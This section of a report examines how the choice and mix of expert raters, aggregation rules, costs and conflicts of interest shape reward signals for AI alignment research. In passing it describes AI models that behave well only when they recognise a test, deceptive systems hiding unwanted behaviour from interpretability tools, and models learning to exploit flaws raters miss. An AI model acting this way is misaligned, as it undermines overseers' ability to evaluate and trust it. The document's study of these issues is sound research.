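A team can raise or lower its average ratings just by recruiting different experts. Alignment researchers belong to several schools, each with its own view of what the central problem is and which work helps with it. Adding raters reduces noise, but if they disagree because they come from different schools, the average still depends on how many the team recruited from each.

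### What each school values

The boundaries between schools are rough, and many researchers would place themselves in more than one.

Researchers who do empirical work on current models value experiments because experiments let them reproduce a failure, measure it and test a fix. They expect to apply their methods to the next generation of models and find out what breaks. Leike's case for iteration, described earlier, is a good statement of this view.

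Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, worry that behaviour alone can mislead, since a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. They therefore give more credit to work that explains why a model behaves as it does. They also disagree about method. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, lists two pieces of work from Google DeepMind that show this. One proposes a "pragmatic" vision for interpretability. The other reports negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into meaningful features, and gives research on them a lower priority.

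Theorists look for results that would hold for systems nobody has built yet. Some work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how any agent could form beliefs and pursue goals. Many theorists would accept the standard set by the Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, that the significance of a paper's main claim should survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Cotton-Barratt cautions against relying on measurement alone, because people may be better at working out which training methods produce aligned systems than at measuring how aligned a system is. In that case, optimising for the best available measurements could produce worse results than following people's reasoning.

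Another school holds that most current work misses the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will have to align the first extremely dangerous system without a second chance, and that methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail at that point. He also argued that most alignment researchers choose problems where they can make visible progress, and that neither talented newcomers nor their funders can tell good work from bad.

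Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training on human feedback, replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. But he thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims, and that people can still learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures even if they get only one chance to align the first dangerous system. This disagreement affects the value of almost every experiment on a current model, and raters could not resolve it by reading a proposal more carefully.

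### What surveys and a journal's scope show

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can do or tend to do. They were less excited about having AI solve alignment, and least excited about theory. They generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Raters from this group might therefore reward evaluations while doubting that such work would be enough to solve alignment.

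The respondents also predicted one another's priorities accurately, so raters could easily drift towards the majority view, even without discussion. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Almost all the respondents came through a post on LessWrong, so they may not have represented the field even in 2024.

A later, broader survey with fewer respondents, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability on a scale from 1 to 5. Nine of the fifteen most promising areas concerned evaluation, detection or monitoring, while theoretical areas clustered at the bottom. The five areas with the least disagreement also involved evaluation, detection or monitoring. Experts disagreed most about areas that involve building safety mechanisms.

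This ranking is limited evidence about the schools. The theory at the bottom was mostly general machine-learning theory, such as why very large networks avoid overfitting, rather than agent foundations. O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability as what $10 million could achieve in two years, which disadvantages slow research. They also encouraged experts to rate only areas they knew well, so each area's score came from a different small panel. The top-ranked area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. An area might rank low because its own specialists are modest about it, and the survey cannot show how specialists in one area would grade work from another.

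Polls by CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, show how much the choice of panel matters. CaML put the same statements to a panel of 14 named researchers and to visitors to the Effective Altruism Forum. One was that, at the margin, work on preventing AI-caused suffering on a vast scale is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to 5, the panel leaned towards agreement by 1.2 points and forum voters towards disagreement by the same amount. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML accepted that the panel was not representative.

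The two groups also differed on whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, a question that affects how they would grade interpretability research. Of the forum's voters, 84% agreed that such systems will be able to do this, while the panel was split almost evenly. The voters were not necessarily researchers, so the gap may reflect a difference in expertise as well as outlook.

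The Alignment Journal's scope differs sharply from the priorities in the surveys. Its editors decline without review any benchmark paper, any evaluation without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and any interpretability result without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of the work that survey respondents liked best would therefore never reach a reviewer. The editors may still see value in this work. The founders chose foundational research partly because machine-learning conferences serve it poorly, and they welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. They also acknowledge that the editors' expertise influences the choice of topics. But a reward model trained on the journal's decisions would learn to mark benchmarks down regardless of the editors' reasons.

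### One proposal, four grades

Suppose a model proposes a benchmark that measures how often five current models lie to their users when honesty would make them fail a task. The grades below are invented.

| School | Grade | Reason | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical work | 5 | It measures a serious failure and lets other researchers test fixes | Comparing several fixes |
| Interpretability | 3 | It shows that models lie but not why, and they may recognise the test | Checking inside the models for signs that they recognise it |
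| Theory | 2 | The result may not outlast the five models | Using the benchmark to test a claim about all models trained in a certain way |
| Most work misses the problem | 1 | A much more capable system could pass, and people would be falsely reassured | Explaining what the result implies about such a system |

The first and third grades have some support. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, four experts rated the importance of research on evaluating deception and similar behaviour at 4.75 on average, and the Alignment Journal would decline this proposal's results without review. The other two grades are guesses based on the schools' arguments.

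A panel of seven empirical researchers, two interpretability researchers and one theorist would give the proposal an average of 4.3. A panel of one empirical researcher, two interpretability researchers, five theorists and two people from the last school would give it 2.3. Either panel could be replaced with new members from the same schools and produce the same average, so a team that measured only reliability would not notice that the average depends on the mix of schools.

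As the last column suggests, disagreement is more useful when raters explain what would change their grade instead of giving only a number. The model can then sometimes satisfy two schools at once, for example by using the benchmark to test a theoretical claim.

### Whether reviewers favour their own school

A school's beliefs can affect how carefully its members check a piece of work, as well as which topics they prefer. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent versions of an invented psychology paper to 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist methods. The invented paper described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it, which critics claimed at the time and behaviourists denied. Every version had the same introduction and methods, but in one the results supported the behaviourists, and in another Mahoney swapped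 the labels on two curves so that the results contradicted them.

| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results support the reviewers' school | Results contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The paper also, by accident, described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of reviewers noticed the mistake when the results supported their school, compared with 71% when the results contradicted it. A team might therefore ask people from rival schools to look for errors even if it does not use their scores.

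Mahoney had only about a dozen reviewers for each version, and their ratings for methods typically differed from their group's average by about two points. More reviewers would reduce this noise, but not the 1.8-point gap between the two versions.

Reviewers may also just prefer positive results. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that Emerson and colleagues sent two versions of a clinical trial, one with a positive finding and one with no difference, to 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often, rated its methods more highly and found fewer errors in it, although no rival schools were involved. This preference may explain part of Mahoney's result, but probably not all of it, because the unwelcome version of Mahoney's paper reported a clear effect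 in the opposite direction rather than no effect. Mahoney could have separated the two explanations by also sending both versions to critics of behaviourism, whose ratings would have gone the other way if reviewers favour their own school.

Sociologists who observed grant committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council described a related bias they called cognitive particularism. They considered it more important than ordinary cronyism, which they thought would have little effect on the overall direction of science.

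Raters might favour their own school even though reviewers in the endocrine disease research competition described earlier gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. That result concerns shared topics, which are different from shared schools. An interpretability researcher might criticise most interpretability proposals harshly and still think agent foundations is a waste of time.

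This bias may also affect ratings of proposals less than ratings of finished papers. Mahoney sent a third group the same paper without any results, and they recommended it about as strongly (3.4) as the group who saw welcome results (3.2). Perhaps they expected the results to support their views. If so, raters of alignment proposals would favour experiments that they expect to confirm what they already believe. Different expectations about results were the most common specific cause of disagreement in TASTE.

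### How the mix of raters changes the winner

Suppose a team asks empirical researchers and theorists to rate three outputs. Output A is a deception benchmark, output B is a theorem about when overseers can detect deception, and output C tests a prediction of such a theorem on current models. For simplicity, everyone in a school gives the same scores. Both schools give C a 4, but empirical researchers give A a 5 and B a 1, while theorists give A a 1 and B a 5.

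| Share of empirical researchers | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Highest average | Preferred most often in pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | A | A |
| 60% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 | C | A |
| 40% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | C | B |
| 20% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 | B | B |

Each output wins under some mix of raters, even if every rater's judgments stay the same. The winner also depends on whether raters score the outputs or compare them in pairs. When 60% of raters are empirical researchers, C has the highest average score, but A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The results differ because empirical researchers only slightly prefer A to C, while theorists strongly prefer C to A, and the comparisons don't record how strong a preference is.

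Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary training on pooled comparisons behaves this way in general. They consider any "hidden context", meaning something that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't see. A rater's school is an example. Given enough comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward model, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count:

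Borda count of an output = average chance that a rater prefers it to another output in the set

Training adjusts the rewards until the model's predicted average win rate for each output equals that output's average win rate in the raters' choices. The predicted rate rises with the output's reward, so an output that wins more often must end up with a higher reward. In the example with 60% empirical researchers, the rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

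The same rewards could come from a pool of raters who all think the three outputs are almost equally good and choose between them noisily. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison from each rater cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between people with strong opposing views. Under some assumptions, two comparisons each are enough. A team should therefore record who made each comparison, even if it plans to pool them.

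Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons removes this information, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the minority. Training on scores that measured how much each user cared would keep the information. Similarly, pooled comparisons could teach a model to stop writing a kind of proposal that one small school considers essential and the others find mildly dull.

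Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every output, comparisons usually rank outputs in order of average worth. The Borda count limits the influence of a small group with extreme opinions, which could be an advantage. But no method can always recover average worth from comparisons alone.

### How the other outputs in the set change the ranking

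Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to favour compromises, but C lost in the example because the set contained only three outputs. If the team adds output D, a mediocre replication that each school ranks below C but above the other school's favourite, C gets the highest reward. With 60% empirical researchers, C now wins 67% of its comparisons, while A still wins 60%.

If the model then writes three paraphrases of A, the benchmark leads again, 55% to 53%. Such near-duplicates are common in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but the team still has to decide how to measure closeness.

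Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. A 51% majority then has the same effect as a 99% majority, and the minority school has no influence on any pair where it loses the vote.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences, offers many other rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of rule can matter with an example in which 23 voters rank three options, here called X, Y and Z.

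| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda count gives Z 25 points, Y 24 and X 20, so Z wins. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the majorities between each pair. Most voters prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X. The rule drops the narrowest of these majorities, X over Y, so Y wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule for combining rankings can satisfy every condition on a short list of plausible ones only if it always follows one person. Teams therefore have to choose between imperfect rules, and Conitzer and colleagues think they should at least do so deliberately.

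Averaging also encourages raters to exaggerate. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks an output deserves a 3 and expects the two other raters to give it a 6 each. By giving it a 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4. The method of Noothigattu and colleagues uses the median, which resists this kind of exaggeration but can also hide a minority school's view. If three empirical researchers give a benchmark a 5 and two theorists give it a 1, the median is 5, the same as if the theorists had also given it a 5.

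### Ways to combine the schools

A team that did not record its raters' schools can still check whether its pool of raters is divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of values for each output rather than a single value. They used a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. In one version of the model, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in value after training on the helpfulness data and 77% after training on the harmlessness data, but only 53% after training on both. A similar drop in the share explained for alignment ratings might reveal a split between schools, though schools probably differ less cleanly than two written criteria do.

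If the team does know its raters' schools, it has several options. The table applies them to outputs A, B and C when 80% of the raters are empirical researchers.

| Method | Highest reward | Who makes the main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by headcount | A | Whoever recruits the raters |
| Equal weight for each school | C | Whoever defines the schools |
| A reward model for each school | A from one model, B from the other | Whoever divides the computing time |
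| Reward only what both schools rate 4 or higher | C | Whoever sets the pass mark |
| A named panel | Depends on the members | Whoever appoints them |

A team that pools the ratings of whoever agrees to take part weights schools by headcount by default. This favours larger schools, and a school may be large because its work is good or because it is easy to fund. The labels may not reflect headcount either if some raters contribute more than others, as in TASTE, where three of the ten researchers supplied most of the labels.

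Giving each school equal weight prevents a large one from dominating, but the result depends on how the team divides the schools. The description above has four schools, while O'Brien and colleagues sorted research into 20 categories. If a team counts evaluations, monitoring and robustness as separate schools, empirical researchers get three votes. Schools with equal weight may also have unequal influence if one uses more of the rating scale. Suppose empirical researchers score two proposals 4 and 3, while theorists score them 1 and 5. The second proposal wins with an average of 4 to 2.5, mainly because the theorists' scores are further apart.

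Training a separate reward model for each school avoids the need for a compromise. Conitzer and colleagues compare this approach to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split into groups. The team can then divide its computing time between schools. But each reward model learns from fewer ratings, so its mistakes may be easier for a model in training to find. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest a single model that takes a rater's characteristics as input and predicts how that person would rate an output. It could learn from everyone's ratings, and the team could then combine the predicted ratings using weights of its choice.

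Halpern and colleagues describe another family of methods, which skip the single reward and train a model towards a mix of outputs that no alternative beats on average in comparisons. This works well when majorities form a cycle, as they do for X, Y and Z, but it does not protect a minority school. If 60% of the raters are empirical researchers, A beats both other outputs, so the model would learn to write only A.

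Requiring approval from several schools gives some protection against blind spots, because a proposal has to convince people who don't share its assumptions. Mahoney's result suggests that such people are also more likely to notice mistakes. But the rule eliminates work that only one school values, and a school that thinks most current work misses the problem could veto almost everything. The Alignment Journal does nearly the opposite, asking that a paper be the most valuable thing to read for "at least some alignment researchers". A team could use both standards, for example by requiring one school's enthusiasm and asking the others only to check for factual errors.

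Unlike an anonymous pool, a named panel lets other people see who the judges are and object to the choice, as the reader of CaML's polls did. However, a small panel's tastes have a large effect on the reward, and the panel would be very small if Yudkowsky is right that few people can recognise good alignment work. There is also no agreed way to identify those people.

### When one school may be wrong

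Conitzer and colleagues focus mainly on people's values. When an AI system affects many people, fairness is a reason to give each of them a say. Fairness doesn't similarly entitle a school of researchers to influence a reward, because its views are largely about what will work and may be false. If Yudkowsky is right, empirical researchers reward methods that will fail when they matter most, while his school would discourage informative experiments if Christiano is right. Giving both schools equal weight therefore means judging them about equally likely to be right.

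Giving rival schools equal weight is reasonable when a team cannot tell which school is best. Suppose three schools each judge which of two proposals is better, and their errors are independent. One school is right 80% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for following a school chosen at random. A team that can identify the best school would do better by following it alone.

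If the team knew how accurate each school was, the best weights would be:

weight of a school = log(chance of being right / chance of being wrong)

The best school would get a weight of 1.39 and the other two 0.41 each, so it would outvote them combined. The calculation assumes that the schools make independent mistakes, which is doubtful because their members share training, colleagues and often employers.

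Teams could estimate these weights for some questions by asking each school to predict the results of planned experiments, then giving schools with good records more weight on similar proposals. This would not settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, which is partly about whether success on current models is evidence about much more capable ones. On such questions, a team has to set the weights by judgment, but it can train copies of a model with different weightings of the schools and check which kinds of proposal score well under all of them.

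## Headcounts and pay records: the size and cost of the pool of raters

A team that wants raters from several schools has to find them in a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that 67 organisations had the equivalent of 604 full-time staff working on technical AI safety in September 2025. Only some of these people could judge any given piece of alignment research, and all of them have other work.

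### How many people work in the field

McAleese listed the organisations and guessed each one's number from its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications. The total includes some people who are not alignment researchers, such as those who work on AI security. But it leaves out many Chinese groups, people who work on safety part-time, and academics who study it without calling themselves safety researchers. Some entries also look low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table, and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted 18 technical staff there, compared with 10 in the table.

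Another reader noticed that McAleese's revised figures for past years were consistently higher than the original ones, and suggested that the true number today might be 50% to 100% higher than the current estimate, or about 900 to 1,200. This inference is shaky because McAleese's new method assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, which inflates the figures for earlier years.

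McAleese estimates that the field grows by about 21% a year, which would make it roughly 770 people by December 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column from March 2026, offers a partial check. It says the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese's table has only 85 people at these companies and does not list xAI. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Mentat points out that Olson did not define a safety role, and a broad count could include policy and content-moderation staff who have never done alignment research.

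Training fellowships bring in people much faster than these totals suggest. One estimate from spring 2026 is that they will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates during the year, about three times the number of established researchers. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but most graduates are junior and still need supervision.

### Who can judge a particular proposal

Many established researchers are also fairly new to the field. If the field grew by 21% a year and nobody left, almost a third of the people McAleese counted had joined within the previous two years. The real share is probably higher, since newcomers also replaced people who left.

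The number of mentors gives a rough idea of the size of the senior pool. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* says that the fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Mentors choose and supervise research projects, which is close to what TASTE's raters had to imagine doing. Other programmes have their own mentors, and some senior researchers do not mentor at all, so the full pool is larger than 100, though still much smaller than 600.

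The pool shrinks again when a proposal requires specialist knowledge. McAleese's table lists eleven people at organisations that focus on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It lists eight at active organisations that focus on agent foundations, plus four at the Alignment Research Center, which does other theoretical work. The panel with five theorists imagined earlier would need five of these twelve people. The table gives each organisation a single category, so it counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability even though some work on other subjects. The specialist figures are therefore too low, but theorists are probably still scarce.

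Teams that need careful ratings of difficult material sometimes do the rating themselves. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected expert ratings of critiques of arguments that no experiment can settle. To measure how well raters agreed, four of the five authors rated every critique in a random subset. They then discussed and updated their ratings in writing and in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours. They resolved most of their large disagreements, but the meetings alone took about 30 hours of expert time.

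### What experts charge

The clearest price for an experienced alignment researcher's time is the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the people who contributed ideas to the study of automated researchers described at the beginning. These people had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study. More senior researchers might ask for more.

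Most journals pay reviewers nothing, so peer review provides few other prices. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026) describes an exception, a psychology journal that pays $100 per review. More than 500 reviewers have registered without paid advertising, and the journal's founder says that attracting authors has been harder than attracting reviewers. That is encouraging for a team recruiting raters, although psychology has far more potential reviewers than alignment research.

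Alignment researchers have begun experimenting with higher payments. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a public assessment of an accepted paper. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost about $850, including the assessment.

The founders of the Alignment Journal planned to pay more, roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They proposed this formula as a starting point:

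payment = ($100 + $20 × pages) × quality multiplier + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the public assessment

The page count excludes appendices. The multiplier is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. A review is early if it arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early earns $500 plus a $100 early bonus, or $600. An excellent review of the same paper that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 plus a $200 early bonus, and writing the assessment adds $300, for a total of $1,500.

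The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Review looks more expensive by comparison when an AI system writes the paper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for its experiments. At that rate, the price of a single $600 review would cover about 150 hours of its work.

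The journal's founders expect that most government employees, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, will have to refuse payment for reviewing, as will foreign graduate students on study visas. McAleese's table lists 50 people at the institute, more than at any other organisation. The founders plan to let these reviewers direct their fee to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

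### Whether a team can pay for quality

Under the journal's formula, a reviewer earns $500 for a 20-page paper only if somebody considers the review excellent. The founders suggest that editors, authors or other reviewers could decide. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested how well such people judge reviews at the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that useless extra text makes a review look better (*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, 2023).

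Researchers took one review of each of ten papers and padded these reviews from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated headings as introductory sentences, copied the summary into other sections, pasted in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Each of 458 conference reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewers) then rated one review, in either its original or padded version, chosen at random. None of them had handled the paper whose review they rated at the conference.

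The padded versions of the reviews scored 0.56 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Among the individual criteria, padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the longer reviews covered nothing new. Padding raised meta-reviewers' ratings by 0.39 points and ordinary reviewers' by 0.58, but there were too few meta-reviewers to show that they were better at ignoring it.

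Authors are not reliable judges either. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after accounting for each review's length and its quality as judged by others. Evaluators in general disagreed about the quality of reviews 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as NeurIPS reviewers disagree about papers.

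Raters can't pad a score from 1 to 5, but Ye and Benton also trained their reward model on written comments. A bonus for good comments would encourage raters to write long ones, and the reward model might then learn from the filler.

A fixed fee per rating rewards raters for rushing. At $25 per rating, a rater who takes ten minutes earns $150 an hour, while one who skims and finishes in five earns $300 an hour. Critics of paid peer review similarly complain that money encourages speed over scrutiny. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but it doesn't reward raters for concentrating.

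A team could instead base a bonus on how many planted errors each rater finds, which doesn't require anyone's opinion of the review. For example, it might add to each batch a few proposals in which the name of a test file reveals the test. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of them. The bonus would reward attention only to the kinds of mistakes the team already knows about.

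### The bill for a training run

The cost of using ratings as reward depends mainly on how long an expert spends on each output. In TASTE, rating a proposal took six minutes, or ten with discussion. The table prices these and other kinds of rating at $150 an hour for 100,000 outputs, about as many scores as Ye and Benton used when they trained directly on their expert's judgments. For alignment research, they matched those results with about a tenth as many ratings by fine-tuning a reward model on the expert's written feedback, so the last column shows that cost too.

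| Type of rating | Time per output | Cost per output | Hours for 100,000 | Cost for 100,000 | Cost for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proposal, one reader | 6 minutes | $15 | 10,000 | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| Short proposal, with discussion | 10 minutes | $25 | 16,700 | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Longer proposal, as at a selection meeting | 30 minutes | $75 | 50,000 | $7.5 million | $750,000 |
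| Full paper | 4 hours | $600 | 400,000 | $60 million | $6 million |

Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes about twelve hours to review, split among three reviewers, which gives the four hours for a full paper. Four hours at $150 an hour comes to $600, the same as the Alignment Journal's ordinary fee for reviewing a 20-page paper and returning the review a week early.

These figures assume one rating per output, so using three raters per output would triple them. They exclude recruitment, software and the cost of checking the raters' work. Each new model also needs fresh ratings, so the cost recurs.

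Reliable labels cost much more than individual ratings. At $150 an hour, the researchers' time for TASTE comes to almost $150 per pair in the benchmark, or $750 if a team can use only the pairs that compare proposals for the same question. At $750 each, 100,000 labels would cost $75 million and take 500,000 hours. A team would not normally need so many clean labels, since a reward model can average out some of the noise in cheaper ones. But if the cheaper ratings agree only slightly more often than chance, as they did in TASTE before discussion, the team may need far more of them than Ye and Benton, whose "expert" was a language model with fairly consistent scores.

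### Why hours may run out before money

If a full-time researcher works 2,000 hours a year, the 600 people in McAleese's headcount work 1.2 million hours a year in total. Rating 100,000 short proposals at ten minutes each would take 1.4% of that time. Reviewing 100,000 full papers at about four hours each would take a third of it.

Each person's workload depends on how many people can do the job. The next table shows that workload for short proposals, split equally among groups of different sizes.

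| Number of raters | Hours each for 100,000 ratings | Hours each for 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 600, everyone in McAleese's count | 28 | 3 |
| 100, about as many as the mentors in a MATS cohort | 167 | 17 |
| 20 specialists | 833 | 83 |
| 8, the agent-foundations staff in McAleese's table | 2,083 | 208 |

The Alignment Journal's founders think researchers should spend no more than a quarter of their working hours on review, because full-time reviewers would stop doing research. A quarter of a working year is 500 hours. Producing 100,000 ratings would put the 20 specialists over that limit and leave the eight agent-foundations researchers no time for anything else.

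A training run also needs its ratings at particular times. Suppose a run lasts four weeks and each expert can spend ten hours a week on it. Rating 100,000 proposals within the run would take about 420 people, more than half of the field at its projected size for December 2026. Rating 10,000 would take about 42. Finding that many is feasible for general empirical proposals but not for a narrow specialism, and the same people may be working for several AI developers at once. The team could pause training to collect ratings more slowly, but then the experts' availability would limit how quickly it could improve the model.

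Higher pay would help only up to a point. If a company needed 10,000 ratings instead of 100,000, it could offer $1,500 an hour and still spend only $2.5 million. That might persuade specialists to set aside their own research, and over several years it might draw more people into the field. It would not increase the number of experienced theorists in time for a training run next month. A company could relieve the shortage sooner if less experienced or AI-assisted raters can do some of the work, but trials would need to test whether they can.

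### The research that rating displaces

At Leike's figure of 1,000 hours per NeurIPS paper, researchers could produce about 17 papers in the 16,700 hours needed for 100,000 short ratings. The argument for using those hours on rating is that a better-trained model can do better work on every later project, while a researcher's own paper adds to the field once.

A simple comparison shows how large the improvement would have to be:

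break-even improvement = value of displaced research / value of the model's research

If the model would otherwise do research worth 500 human papers over its period of use, the ratings must raise the value of that research by 3.4% to make up for the 17 lost papers. If its research would be worth only 50 papers, the ratings must raise its value by 34%. If a tenth as many ratings were needed, both percentages would also fall to a tenth. As AI systems take on more alignment research, even a small gain in quality could justify a large amount of expert time.

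The calculation treats all expert hours as equally valuable, so it probably understates how much research is lost to rating. The best-qualified raters often supervise other researchers, and organisations already struggle to find enough supervisors. A mentor who spends an hour rating proposals might otherwise have spent it improving several junior researchers' projects. If a mentor's hour is worth three ordinary research hours, the 3.4% threshold rises to about 10%.

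The size of the improvement is also unknown, and training on the ratings could make the model's research worse. If the model learns to exploit flaws that raters overlook, it will produce more misleading results the more research it does, which makes the ratings a worse investment.

A team can test whether training on expert ratings improves a model's research before it commits thousands of hours. A first batch of 1,000 ratings would take about 170 hours and cost $25,000. Experts who had not rated that batch could then compare the model's research from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The comparison could include some projects that agents had carried out. If these experts saw no improvement, the team could look for a fault in its ratings or training method before asking raters for more time.

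## Evidence on conflicts of interest among raters

The field is so small that a team will probably have to recruit raters who could gain or lose from the research they judge. For example, safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI know the most advanced models best, but they work for the companies whose models write much of the research.

### What raters stand to gain

Anthropic's IPO on November 19, 2026 raised the financial stakes for its staff. At the offer price of $83 a share, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in stock, or $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Holdings varied widely, with at least 400 early hires holding $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports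 its 2026 earnings. Someone with an average holding who sold as much as possible would still have about $24 million in shares, so a 1% fall in the price would cost them about $240,000.

One employee's low score for one proposal will not affect the share price. Employees have a stronger financial interest when they judge whether a new model is safe to release, or whether a method the company relies on works.

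Raters can have a financial stake in an AI company without working for one. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports estimates that the IPO made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Some of the former employees may now work for universities or nonprofits. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could come to more than $100 billion. If some of that money pays for alignment research, even researchers who own no shares may depend on the company's success.

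Other raters depend on grants, often from a few funders, and may hesitate to mark down the kind of work those funders support. The Alignment Journal relied on one pooled fund for its first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One of its advisers works at OpenAI, and one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind. This shows how hard it is to assemble senior judges without such ties, though the ties are not evidence of bias.

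Raters can also have a personal stake in a proposal's content. It may include praise for their method, citations of their papers, or an experiment that would make their current project redundant. This differs from loyalty to a school of thought, because two interpretability researchers can share the same views of the field and still be rivals.

### Staff surveys as evidence about a company's own models

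Anthropic already uses its employees' judgments as evidence about risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on a survey of staff who used the model, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar section. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company surveyed 16 employees and used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research.

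METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

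METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up on only the low scores or only the high ones can distort a result even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten people rate a proposal that deserves a 3. Six give it a 3, two misread it and give it a 1, and two misread it and give it a 5, so the average is 3. If the team queries only the two who gave a 1 and they change their scores to 3, the average rises to 3.4.

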